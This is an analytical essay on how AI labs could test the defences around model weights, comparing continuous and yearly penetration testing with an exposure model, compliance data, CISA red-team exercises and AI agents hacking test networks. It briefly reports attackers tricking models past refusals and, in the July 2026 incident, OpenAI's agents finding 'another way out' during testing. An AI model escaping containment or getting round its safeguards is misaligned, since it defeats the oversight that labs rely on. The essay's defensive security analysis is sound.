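Labs do publish figures on how much code they write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the code each engineer merged into the company's main codebase per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and then began to climb. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) warns that this doesn't mean eight times as much research. It probably doesn't mean eight times as many new attack paths either.

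In February 2026 OpenAI described a project in which three engineers directing AI agents merged about 1,500 pull requests, or proposed code changes, in five months, which was 3.5 per engineer per day. Brekelmans (2026) reports in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* that nine Microsoft engineers merged 1,211 on October 21. That is about 135 each, which would leave less than four minutes per change in an eight-hour day. Automated checks and AI reviewers examined every change, and the engineers concentrated on the riskier ones rather than trying to read them all. One day's count may well be a record, so it is weak evidence of what happens in an ordinary week.

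Companies have also become more willing to replace whole programs. Engineer's Codex (2026) argues in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* that AI has changed the economics of rewriting, and lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord. GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent to the programming language Rust in about 14.5 weeks while still releasing new versions, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size, about 800,000 lines, "wasn't affordable before agents". GitHub needed only 128 pull requests for it, about a tenth of what the Microsoft team merged in a day, so the number of pull requests is a poor measure of how much code has changed.

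The rewrite of Bun matters more for AI labs, because Bun is part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer, supervising about 64 copies of Claude at a time, ported 535,496 lines of code to Rust in 11 days. The team merged the result on May 14, and Claude Code began using it on June 17. If a tester had examined an engineer's laptop in early May, the engineer's main tool could have been running on a different program seven weeks later.

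Rewriting Bun in Rust made old test results inaccurate by removing some bugs and adding others. Many of Bun's earlier bugs were memory errors, such as using a piece of memory after giving it up, and Rust's compiler rejects most code of that kind. But the rewrite also introduced 19 known regressions, which are failures in things that used to work. In one, a placeholder number lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects reached the new limit and triggered an old counting error that had been copied from the original code. The new version then crashed instead of writing past the end of a list. The old flaw had become easier to reach but less dangerous, and testing the old program would not have revealed either change.

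These cases show that code can change much faster than yearly tests can track, but they are weaker evidence about attack paths. The path in the laptop example depends on an automated account with forgotten access to the weights, and rewriting a program in Rust doesn't change that permission. OpenAI's rework of privileges and internal boundaries in its research environment, which took a few weeks, is more relevant. It was meant to close attack paths, but a large migration of permissions can also open some by mistake.

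### How controls lapse between audits

The payment-card industry has better data on how defences decay, although it dates from before AI agents wrote most of the code at leading labs. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* covers companies that must follow PCI DSS. Assessors check these companies some months before the annual assessment, when the companies have had less time to fix problems. Nearly all of them had passed an earlier assessment.

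In 2015, 48.4% of companies still had every required control in place at the interim check. The share peaked at 55.4% in 2016, fell to 27.9% in 2019, and was 14.3% in 2023. Verizon's earlier release, *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment* (2015), found that 29% of companies remained fully compliant less than a year after passing.

The 2023 figure looks worse than it is, because a company fails if it lacks a single control. Between 2015 and 2023, the share of companies with every control in place fell by more than two thirds, but the average company improved, lacking 4.5% of the controls instead of 6.8%. Verizon attributes the drop in full compliance partly to the work of moving to a new version of the standard. The mix of companies also changed, and Verizon's *The state of compliance* (2022) attributes much of a jump in 2020 to a larger share of data from Asia and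 the Pacific. I'd put little weight on the trend, but the level is informative, because no more than 56% of companies kept everything in place in any of the nine years.

The requirement to test systems and networks regularly had the lowest compliance of the 12 main requirements in every year from 2014 to 2023. In 2023, only 47.6% of companies met it in full at the interim check. Companies also need an inventory of their machines and software to know what to test, and assessors found 25.4% of the inventory checks failing in 2023, up from 11.4% the year before.

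A missing control doesn't necessarily create an attack path, since some of the controls are written policies. Verizon also doesn't say when each control lapsed, or whether it had ever worked properly. The data support the view that a yearly audit leaves gaps open for months, but they can't show how quickly new gaps appear.

### A simple model of exposure

To see how much that rate matters, suppose attack paths open at random, at an average rate of L per week. If a test has just found a lab completely clean, the chance that no new path has opened t weeks later is e^(−Lt). At one new path every ten weeks (L = 0.1), the chance falls to a half after seven weeks and to about 0.5% after a year. At one every hundred weeks (L = 0.01), it is still 59% after a year, so both sides could be right about different labs.

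Real tests also miss things, and repairs take time. Let a lab test every T weeks, let each test find any given open path with probability p, and let each repair take r weeks. A path that opens at a random moment waits T/2 weeks on average for the next test. If each test has the same independent chance p of finding it, the average number of tests needed is 1/p. The first of these comes after T/2 weeks and the other 1/p − 1 take T weeks each. Adding the repair gives:

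Mean exposure time = T × (1/p − 1/2) + r

The average number of open paths is L times the mean exposure time. For the same reason, a shop where two customers arrive per minute and each stays ten minutes has 20 customers inside on average.

The table uses L = 0.1 and r = 4. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them at an AI lab.

| Testing | T (weeks) | p | Mean exposure (weeks) | Average open paths |
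|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 52 | 0.8 | 43 | 4.3 |
| Yearly, never misses | 52 | 1 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Quarterly | 13 | 0.8 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| Weekly | 1 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 0.85 |
| Daily | 1/7 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 0.46 |

A weekly test that misses four paths in five does much better than a yearly test that misses none. The weekly test would match the ordinary yearly one even if each run had only a 2.5% chance of finding a given path. This is the strongest argument for frequent testing, but it depends heavily on the assumption that each run has an independent chance of finding a path that earlier runs missed.

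With the yearly test, the number of open paths follows a cycle that the averages don't show. The lab has about 6.5 open paths just before the testers arrive and about 1.7 once it has repaired what they found. The number then climbs again for 48 weeks. A lab that tells customers about its security just after the repairs is describing its best week of the year. One path in five is still open after its first test, so it stays open for more than a year.

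Testing more often has limits. With daily tests, repairs account for four of the 4.6 weeks of exposure, so hourly tests would shorten it by less than another week. An attacker needs only one open path, and if paths open independently, the lab that tests weekly has at least one open 57% of the time. To have none open 90% of the time, it would need to cut average exposure to about one week, which is impossible while repairs take four. It would have to repair faster or create fewer paths. Sceptics of testing recommend the latter, for instance by simplifying the systems around the weights.

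### When every run misses the same paths

Now suppose the weekly test can never find 30% of the paths, perhaps because they start from a supplier's account and the test always starts from a staff laptop. The paths it can find behave as before and contribute about 0.6 open paths on average. The others open at a rate of 0.03 a week, or about three every two years, and the weekly test never closes any of them.

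If the lab runs only the weekly test, the invisible paths accumulate without limit. For more than two years, the lab still has fewer open paths than one that runs only a yearly test, and its weekly results look excellent throughout. After about 124 weeks, both labs have 4.3 open paths, and the first lab's number keeps growing. In practice, engineers would close some invisible paths by accident when they rebuilt things. If each path stayed open for two years on average before this happened, the number of invisible paths would level off at about three.

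Adding the yearly test changes the result greatly. If it detects all the paths, those invisible to continuous testing stay open for 43 weeks on average, which leaves about 1.3 of them open. With the 0.6 visible ones, the lab has about 1.9 open paths, less than half as many as with the yearly test alone. This seems to me the best argument for using both.

In most tests, some paths are much harder to find than others, rather than completely invisible. Suppose each weekly run has a 39% chance of finding an easy path and a 1% chance of finding a hard one, and half the paths are hard. A single run still finds 20% of paths on average, as in the table. But easy paths stay open for about six weeks and hard ones for about 104, so the average is 55 weeks, which is worse than with the yearly test.

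Repeated test runs miss the same weaknesses, especially if they use the same model, starting point and instructions. Breach and attack simulation (BAS) software is the extreme case because it repeats a fixed list of attacks. Running the list a second time on an unchanged network finds almost nothing new, so a nightly run is useful only for catching what changed during the day.

A lab can vary its test runs by changing the model, the starting point and the goal. Yearly tests can be too similar too if the same firm does them each time, which further supports the Bank of England's advice to change providers.

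### What the economic models leave out

Economists have also asked when penetration tests are worth the money. Böhme and Félegyházi (2010), in *Optimal Information Security Investment with Penetration Testing*, model a defender who faces several possible attacks but doesn't know exactly which is cheapest for the attacker. A penetration test reveals the weakest point before the attacker uses it. They prove that a defender who starts testing should continue until the system reaches a secure state, and find that testing almost always makes security spending more efficient.

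This is a useful criticism of the four-week engagement. If testers are still finding easy routes to the weights in week four, the lab should probably extend the contract instead of waiting a year. But in this model the weaknesses stay fixed, so the defender can eventually finish working through them. In the exposure model new paths keep opening, and the system stays secure only until the next one does. The two models fit together fairly well, since a lab can test until the testers stop finding easy routes and start again when the system has changed enough.

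The 2010 model builds on work by Böhme and Moore (2010), in which a defender can sensibly underinvest at first, let attackers reveal the weakest point, and then fix it. That may suit a company that loses a little money to fraud each month, but it is a poor way to protect model weights, because a thief only needs to copy them once. In some later models, a defender can spend resources to check whether an attacker already controls a system, which would reveal a past theft to a lab but wouldn't undo it.

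### Testing when something changes

If a lab's test results go out of date because its systems change, it could test after changes instead of on a fixed schedule. Payment-card rules require retesting after a significant change, but someone has to decide which changes are significant. A lab that makes hundreds of changes a week has to make that decision more often than once a year.

For the weights, the changes that matter are mostly those that affect who or what can reach them:

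| Change | How the lab can notice it | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| An account gains access to weight storage, perhaps through a group or another account | Compare a map of permissions with yesterday's | Read a dummy file through the new route |
| Two separate parts of the network become connected | Compare network settings, and try connections from each type of machine | Cross from one part to the other |
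| A new copy of the weights appears | Search all storage for very large files | Repeat known attacks against the new location |
| New or rewritten software handles logins, isolation or outgoing data | Watch releases from the build system | Attack that software, and repeat old findings against it |
| Somebody publishes a flaw in software the lab uses | Match the notice against the inventory | Check whether the flaw can be exploited on the lab's machines |
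| A better attack agent becomes available | Compare agents on planted weaknesses | Repeat old tests that found nothing |

In the last two cases, old results lose value even though nothing at the lab has changed, so a lab that monitors only its own code would miss both.

The map of permissions in the first row is needed because two changes that are harmless separately may together open a path from staff laptops to the weights. A map drawn after the second change would show that path. SpecterOps' BloodHound draws such maps. The map has to come from the live system, since an engineer who fixes an urgent problem by hand may never record the change in the build system. The map also depends on the inventory, one of the controls that lapsed most often in Verizon's data.

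Sorting changes this way means the lab needs fewer testers. If only 5% of the 200 weekly changes in the earlier example affect access to the weights, two or three testers could check them instead of 50. But if the lab wrongly decides that a change doesn't matter, any attack path the change creates stays open until a scheduled test finds it.

The exposure model gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose that testing after each important change finds half of all new paths immediately, and the yearly test has its usual chance of finding the others. The first half stay open only for the four weeks of repair and the rest for 43 weeks, so the average is 23.5 weeks. The lab would get the same average by doing its full test twice a year. Which option is cheaper depends on the lab, but with testing after changes, the engineer who made the change still remembers why.

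Bun's developers did something similar after their rewrite, completing 11 rounds of security review with an AI tool and fixing what it found. They also set up software to feed malformed input around the clock to all of Bun's parsers, which read code and data files. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 fixes, which people reviewed. A test triggered by a change protects users best if it finishes before the change reaches them, but Sumner doesn't say how many of the review rounds came before June 17, when Claude Code's users began to run the new version.

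Scheduled tests would still be necessary, because an attack path that was already open before the lab drew its first map would not trigger a test, and neither would a change that nobody thought to watch for.

### What a lab would need to measure

A lab could start keeping records now that would mostly settle the disagreement. For every attack path that anyone finds, the lab should work out from its logs when the path opened and which change opened it. Most test reports give only the date of discovery. The lab could use the opening dates to estimate L and the causes to see whether a few kinds of change open most of the paths. If they do, testing after those changes would catch many of those paths.

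This count leaves out paths that nobody has found. To estimate how many there are, the lab could have outside testers and its own agents attack the same frozen copy of the network without sharing results. Suppose the outsiders find eight paths and the agents six, with four on both lists. The agents found half of the outsiders' paths. If they also found half of all the paths, there are 12 in total, and two are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy ones. The four paths that only the outsiders found also indicate what the weekly test misses.

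To measure p, the lab can plant weaknesses and count how many the weekly test finds over several runs. A single run can't show whether the test keeps missing the same paths. A test with an independent 20% chance of finding each path on each run would find 89% of them within ten runs. If half the paths are easy and found 39% of the time, and the other half are hard and found 1% of the time, the test would also find about 20% in one run, but only 54% within ten. The planted weaknesses should include some designed by outsiders, since the lab's staff will tend to plant the kinds they already know to look for.

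Even with good records, a single lab would be slow to estimate L. At L = 0.1 it would expect about five new paths a year, and anything from two to nine would be unsurprising, so after a year it couldn't distinguish that rate from L = 0.05. Ten similar labs that pooled their counts could distinguish the two rates within a year, because they would expect about 52 new paths at the higher rate and 26 at the lower one.

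## Whether testing finds the attacks a capable state would use

The exposure model treats all open paths as equal, but an intelligence service that wants an AI model's weights can choose its path. It would probably choose one that tests rarely find, such as a route through a supplier or an unpublished flaw. A lab could close 90% of the open paths and still leave the most important one open. Supporters of occasional expert engagements argue that only skilled attackers with plenty of time find such paths. Supporters of continuous testing reply that states usually get in through ordinary weaknesses, and that AI agents can now find difficult ones too.

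### What testers need to stand in for a state

According to RAND, a leading state hacking group might put 100 specialists on an operation for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks. The EU's standard team of three testers has 36 person-weeks. A top-priority operation using 1,000 people for three years would have more than 4,000 times as much labour as the testers. RAND points out that budgets understate the difference, because a state can reuse tools it has already built at little extra cost.

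No lab can buy that much labour, but it can hand its testers some of the things a state would spend the labour on.

| What a state can get | What a lab can give its testers | What the test still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A year's study of the network | Design documents, source code and a map of permissions | Whether an attacker could learn as much from outside |
| A recruited or planted employee | An ordinary employee's credentials, or a volunteer who follows instructions | Whether staff would refuse a bribe or report it |
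| A flaw nobody has published | Permission to step past one barrier as if they had such a flaw | Whether the flaw exists |
| A supplier's access | An account like the supplier's, or a harmless package sent the way updates arrive | The supplier's own defences |
| Entry to a building | Permission to walk in and plug in a harmless device | Force and threats |
| Patience | A contract that lets them wait for months | Operations that last for years |

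RAND's advice on red teams follows a similar logic. Its demands grow with the security level, and each level includes everything below it:

- SL1: the lab's own staff look for flaws at least once a year.
- SL2: an accredited outside firm reviews and attacks the system before the lab considers it secure. The lab also runs a bug bounty and sends its staff fake phishing emails.
- SL3: the lab's security team attacks its own systems continuously, with special attention to the software through which people use the weights. An elite outside team gets substantial funding, the design and code, employee credentials, and any other access it asks for that would let it test another part of the system. Testers also try to get into the buildings.
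- SL4: the outside team has a proven record against foreign intelligence services. Testers start on the server that holds the weights and look for creative ways to get data out, while software inside the same protected area keeps trying to copy itself and contact the internet.
- SL5: a dedicated group of top specialists searches for unpublished flaws in whatever the lab depends on.

RAND recommends both continuous testing and outside experts from SL3 upwards, so its advice doesn't fully support either side. The advice also dates from 2024, when AI agents were much weaker. A lab could now have models do some of the searching that RAND assigned to specialists.

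RAND recommends two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer is a defence that should hold even if all the others have failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the lab should treat its whole security as having failed. Suppose a lab has four layers, and a given team could beat each of them 30% of the time. A team that starts outside and must beat all four will reach the weights in less than 1% of engagements, so the lab will nearly always get a clean report. If the team instead starts just in front of each layer, it will beat at least one of them 76% of the time. A state that knows of a few unpublished flaws could skip some of the layers, so the second kind of test gives a much better idea of how the lab would fare against such a state.

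Attacks that work through people are harder for testers to imitate. RAND's experts estimated that the chance of an attacker getting its own candidate hired at an average technology company with basic security is no more than 20% for a criminal syndicate, 40–60% for a leading state group, and more than 80% for a top-priority state operation. A lab could ask testers to send a false applicant, but the testers can't threaten its employees. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about research ideas consistently ranked recruiting and manipulating people as the most important threat, and a lab that tests only its network doesn't test for it.

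Physical attacks can be cheap to test. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. A tester could leave a few in meeting rooms and see who uses one.

### How long human teams went unnoticed

The best public evidence on long exercises comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US government networks and infrastructure such as water and power. It occasionally publishes what its red team did.

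In 2022 the red team attacked a large infrastructure operator with several sites. The team gained lasting access, moved between sites and reached machines next to the operator's most sensitive business systems (CISA, 2023). A multifactor authentication prompt kept the team out of one of those systems. It had a workable plan for getting into another, but the exercise ended before it could finish, whereas a real attacker would have carried on. The operator never detected the team, although CISA credited the operator with "a mature cyber posture".

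A year later CISA ran SILENTSHIELD, an exercise in which the team imitates a state's hackers without warning and measures how long it can stay inside. The eight-month exercise targeted a civilian federal agency, according to Security Boulevard's *Response to CISA Advisory (AA24-193A)* (2024). The team exploited a known flaw that the agency hadn't patched, then used phishing. Five months in, CISA told the agency's security staff about the attack and learned that they hadn't noticed it. SecurityWeek reports that by then the team had reached some of the agency's most valuable servers, none of which had noticeable extra protection. The team had also broken into a partner organisation and used that access to attack another.

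CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, covers a three-month exercise at another infrastructure organisation. The red team got in through a web shell, a small program for controlling a server remotely, left over from an earlier security assessment. The defenders noticed some of the team's activity but didn't respond effectively.

*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports the latest results, from August 2026, for two organisations that CISA attacked at the same time. At a government body, the team sent phishing emails from an internal address, took over several workstations and then reached sensitive systems. It also read the security staff's email and saw that they were receiving alerts about the attack but not acting on them. Thousands of false alarms, some rated more severe, had buried the real ones. At a water organisation, three employees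 clicked on a malicious link, and the defenders isolated their machines after 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

The water organisation did much better but was still vulnerable. After the defenders shut the team out, contacts inside the organisation gave it a machine with the access it would otherwise have had. The team then reached sensitive business systems and the cloud before the defenders caught it again, next to the industrial equipment. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, stresses that the team gained full control of the central login system at both organisations. If CISA had stopped when the phishing failed, the water organisation would have learned that its alarms worked, but not what an attacker who got past them could reach.

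Both organisations also lacked a Microsoft control that restricts where automated accounts can log in from, and neither had a process for cancelling stolen login tokens. An AI lab with the same two gaps would be badly exposed to the attack in the laptop example, which uses an automated account.

CISA doesn't name the organisations, so outsiders can't look up their audit results. US law requires an independent evaluation of every federal agency's security programme each year, so the SILENTSHIELD agency had very probably been audited routinely. Whether or not it passed, those audits didn't prevent five months of undetected access. CISA's description of the infrastructure operator as "mature" is a general judgement, not an audit result, but it suggests that an organisation can look good to specialists and still miss an intruder.

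These cases partly support both continuous testing and periodic red-team assessment. The individual weaknesses were ordinary, and frequent automated tests could have found several of them. A scanner looks for known flaws, a good inventory might have listed the web shell, and a purple-team session would have shown that false alerts were obscuring real ones. But only a long exercise could show that such weaknesses together allowed five months of access. Five organisations are too few to support a failure rate, particularly since most of them asked to be tested.

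### How deep AI agents can get

It has recently become harder to argue for expert engagements on the grounds that software finds shallow flaws and people find deep ones. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, an agent system built for the study, placed second overall, ahead of nine of the professionals. It found nine valid flaws, and 82% of its reports were correct. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional.

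The study provides strong evidence about breadth but little about depth. Participants worked for up to ten hours, whereas most penetration tests last one or two weeks, so the professionals had no time for the slow work that supposedly sets them apart. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The sample was also too small for meaningful statistical tests.

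A year later, AISI ran a much harder test. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that specialists spent five months building the network with help from the NCSC and expected it to withstand attack for some time. The imaginary company does sensitive commercial research, so it is a fair stand-in for an AI lab.

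| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

No human helped the models. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The model's median run cost $168. Three professionals working full time for 12 weeks at $60 an hour would cost about $86,000, enough for roughly 500 runs at that median cost.

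Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The missing safeguards matter little to a lab that tests itself, since it can switch off its own model's safeguards. The missing defenders matter more, because a state has to stay hidden for weeks or months, and an agent that sets off 50 alarms on its way to the weights would fail against a team like the water organisation's. Because of the error, it is unclear whether the models could have got in from the intended starting point.

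Even so, occasional expert assessments are no longer the only way to test networks and software in depth. In every run they completed, two AI models found a way in where specialists had tried to leave none.

Irregular, the firm that supplied the environments for Anthropic's misconfigured tests, also measures how well models find unpublished flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard set than on the Medium one, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. But neither model solved any Elite challenges, which suggests that the best human specialists can still find flaws that GPT-6 Astra can't.

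Labs should therefore spend less on having experts search for paths through their networks, which agents do cheaply, and more on having experts do what agents can't yet do. They can talk a helpdesk into resetting a password, walk into a data centre, pose as a supplier, or stay hidden while defenders are looking for them. Agents are most likely to replace tests like the four-week engagement described earlier, which starts on a staff laptop and stays on the network.

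### When attackers have the same agents

Attackers can use these models too, if they can get them. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to refuse requests for forbidden hacking help, and reports that it refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried a single request up to eight times would get help about half the time. But an intrusion takes many requests, and OpenAI watches high-risk accounts more closely, so the refusals probably stop most criminals. They would not stop a state that trains its own model or steals someone else's.

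A lab that attacks its own systems has some advantages over a capable state. It can give its agents the source code and the map of permissions, and run them hundreds of times without having to avoid detection. A lab that develops a leading model can also use it before anyone outside has it. An attacker with the same model still starts with less information and has to avoid triggering alarms.

These advantages disappear if the lab is slow to test with new models. A lab that attacked its network with GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026 and found nothing might have felt safe, although GPT-6 Astra could perhaps have found a way in within hours that autumn. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). For network attacks, the depth of testing now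 depends partly on its frequency, because a yearly engagement could easily miss two or three generations of models.

### Would tests have prevented past losses?

Real thefts and leaks are another check on the methods. RAND counted one or perhaps two leading models that had leaked irreversibly by 2024. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of its models.

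These leaks support the sceptics of testing. No test of either company's network would have prevented them, because the people involved had received the weights legitimately. A red team asked to imitate an approved researcher could have pointed out that nothing stopped the researcher from publishing the files, but Meta did not need a red team to know that. A safer design would have let the researchers use the model on Meta's computers without receiving the weights.

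In the third case, a state attacked a supplier. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read email at about 25 organisations, including US government agencies. Microsoft also supplies the cloud and the login system on which OpenAI built its research environment. A customer's penetration test couldn't have found the problem, because customers aren't allowed to attack Microsoft's signing system.

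Microsoft's own red team had a better chance. The stolen key was meant for consumer accounts, but a second flaw made Microsoft's systems accept it for business email too. A rule such as "a consumer key never opens a business mailbox" is easy to test every day with a script or an AI agent. Thinking of the rule beforehand is harder, and an outside expert who had studied login systems for years might have been the most likely person to do it. Customers could have used purple teaming to check whether their logs would reveal somebody reading mail with a forged login. That wouldn't have stopped the theft, but it could have shortened it. A US agency discovered the intrusion from unusual entries in its own logs.

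In the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, AI agents found the attack path themselves, so an authorized test using the same agents could probably have found it first.

Publicly known state attacks are a biased sample. National-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public, and most long-running state intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. The attacks that people discover are likely to be noisier and more careless than the rest. So the public record probably makes states look more dependent on ordinary weaknesses than they are, and it can't show how often a state has taken a path that no tester would have found.

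### An experiment with planted paths

A lab could compare the two approaches by planting attack paths in one network and seeing which ones each approach finds. The paths would be designed by people who have run state cyber operations and work for neither team. Ten might be shallow, with one or two ordinary weaknesses each, and ten deep, with at least four steps, one of which depends on a supplier's account, a cooperative employee or a new flaw written into the lab's own software.

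Each team would get its own copy of the network, so that repairs prompted by one team don't close attack paths for the other. The continuous team would use attack simulation, AI agents and in-house attackers throughout the year. The expert team would spend the same total budget on a single 12-week engagement starting on a random date. Both copies would need working defenders who don't know about the paths, since the lack of such defenders was the main weakness of the Zero Energy result.

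Half the planted paths of each kind should be open from the first day, and the others should open on random dates during the year. The paths open from the start would show which team can find deep paths at all, and the later ones would show how much the experts miss because a path opens after they have left. The organisers should also count real paths that nobody planted, because the planted ones include only what their designers thought of.

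Running the experiment at one lab wouldn't be enough. The experts might find seven of the ten deep paths and the continuous team three, but a difference at least that large would occur about 18% of the time even if the two teams were equally good. If four labs ran the experiment and got the same proportions, 28 out of 40 against 12 out of 40, a difference that large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times.

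If the experts outperformed the continuous teams by that much, labs would have good reason to pay for long engagements, even if that meant testing less often. If the continuous teams did as well on deep paths, labs could reserve the experts for testing people, buildings and suppliers, which a copy of a network can't reproduce. If both teams missed most of the deep paths, a lab worried about state attackers would do better to spend its next million dollars on limiting how fast data can leave.

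## Whether findings are fixed before they are exploited

Attackers can use an attack path until somebody closes it, however early a tester found it. Continuous testing finds weaknesses all year, but the engineers who must fix them have other work. Critics say the lab may end up with a longer list of known weaknesses and much the same defences. Advocates reply that AI can help fix weaknesses faster as well as find them faster.

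### How the repair queue grows

Suppose a lab's engineers can repair 20 findings a week, take them in order of arrival, and start the year with none outstanding.

| New findings per week | Repaired in the year | Still open at the end | Wait for the next finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 780 | Almost none | Under a week |
| 25 | 1,040 | 260 | 13 weeks |
| 30 | 1,040 | 520 | 26 weeks |
| 40 | 1,040 | 1,040 | 52 weeks |

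Above 20 findings a week, more testing doesn't lead to more repairs. The exposure model assumed that repairs take four weeks. If they take 26 weeks instead, the model's weekly test leaves paths open for about 30 weeks on average, no better than a flawless yearly test with prompt repairs.

The extra findings do let the lab choose what to repair first, but ranking them by severity alone can put them in the wrong order. In the laptop example, the automated account's forgotten permission might get a low score and go unrepaired for a year while the lab fixes flaws that give an attacker no further access. A lab also needs to rank findings by the attack paths they belong to.

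A long queue of unfixed findings is also dangerous because an intruder who reads it can learn where the open weaknesses are and often how to exploit them. This is plausible, since CISA's red team was able to read the security staff's email at one government body.

Reports of flaws are multiplying while the capacity to repair them barely grows, which the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* compares to an economy with rising prices and stagnant output.

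### How long repairs take

The best data cover flaws in widely used software, especially those in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have already used. Verizon's 2026 breach report examined how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with them. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws that affected them, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the median number of listed flaws that an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16.

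The security company Qualys gave Verizon more than a billion repair records, which suggest that the growing workload explains most of the decline. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that the median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing it stayed at nine days, and that organisations closed more flaws than in any earlier year. But the number of cases, counting each affected machine separately, grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over four yearly reports. The share still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw fell from about 45% to 35%, yet the number still open rose from 31 million to 184 million. Some of that growth could be because Qualys scanned more machines. Abbasi concludes that companies need automated repair, and Qualys sells repair software.

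The nine-day and 43-day medians are compatible because Verizon's 43-day median covers the time until an organisation has fully patched the flaw. If a lab patches 190 of its 200 machines in nine days and the last ten in 43, an attacker can exploit the flaw on those ten for the whole 43 days.

Other measurements show slower repairs. The credit-rating company Moody's found that flaws with known exploitation took a median of 87 days to patch after becoming public, and other flaws took a median of 107 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Moody's used data from February 2026, so repair times may have changed since.

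The most relevant figure for the laptop example comes from Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), which reports that half of all weak passwords and permission errors at companies' outside suppliers took close to eight months to fix. A software maker supplies a ready-made patch, but someone removing a permission has to work out which jobs depend on it, and the person who granted it may have left.

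AI labs can be much faster in an emergency. JFrog, a supplier whose software was involved in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, says OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. But a patch fixes only known flaws, and OpenAI's agents found another way out a day after testing resumed.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

Google's threat researchers measure the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates the latest figure at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch came out.

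Patching quickly can still prevent attacks despite that average. If attackers exploit three flaws five days after the patch and a fourth 43 days before it, the average is also minus seven days, but a company that patches within four days fixes three of the four in time.

Patches also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maker repaired. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to the report's figures, as given by the news site The Record, monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google attributes the increase in exploitation mainly to faster attacks on flaws that already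 have patches. One group exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven.

Attackers have since automated more of this. In November 2026 Google reported that an AI framework had turned patches into working attacks without human help (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Russian-speaking hackers used such a system for what Google calls the first fully automated cyberattack, according to Otto (2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, describes an earlier campaign in which one person directed a few hundred agents against print-management software. The agents broke into a first victim within four hours of starting, using two flaws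 disclosed four days earlier. The campaign used a cheap model that anyone can download, and eventually compromised 395 organisations.

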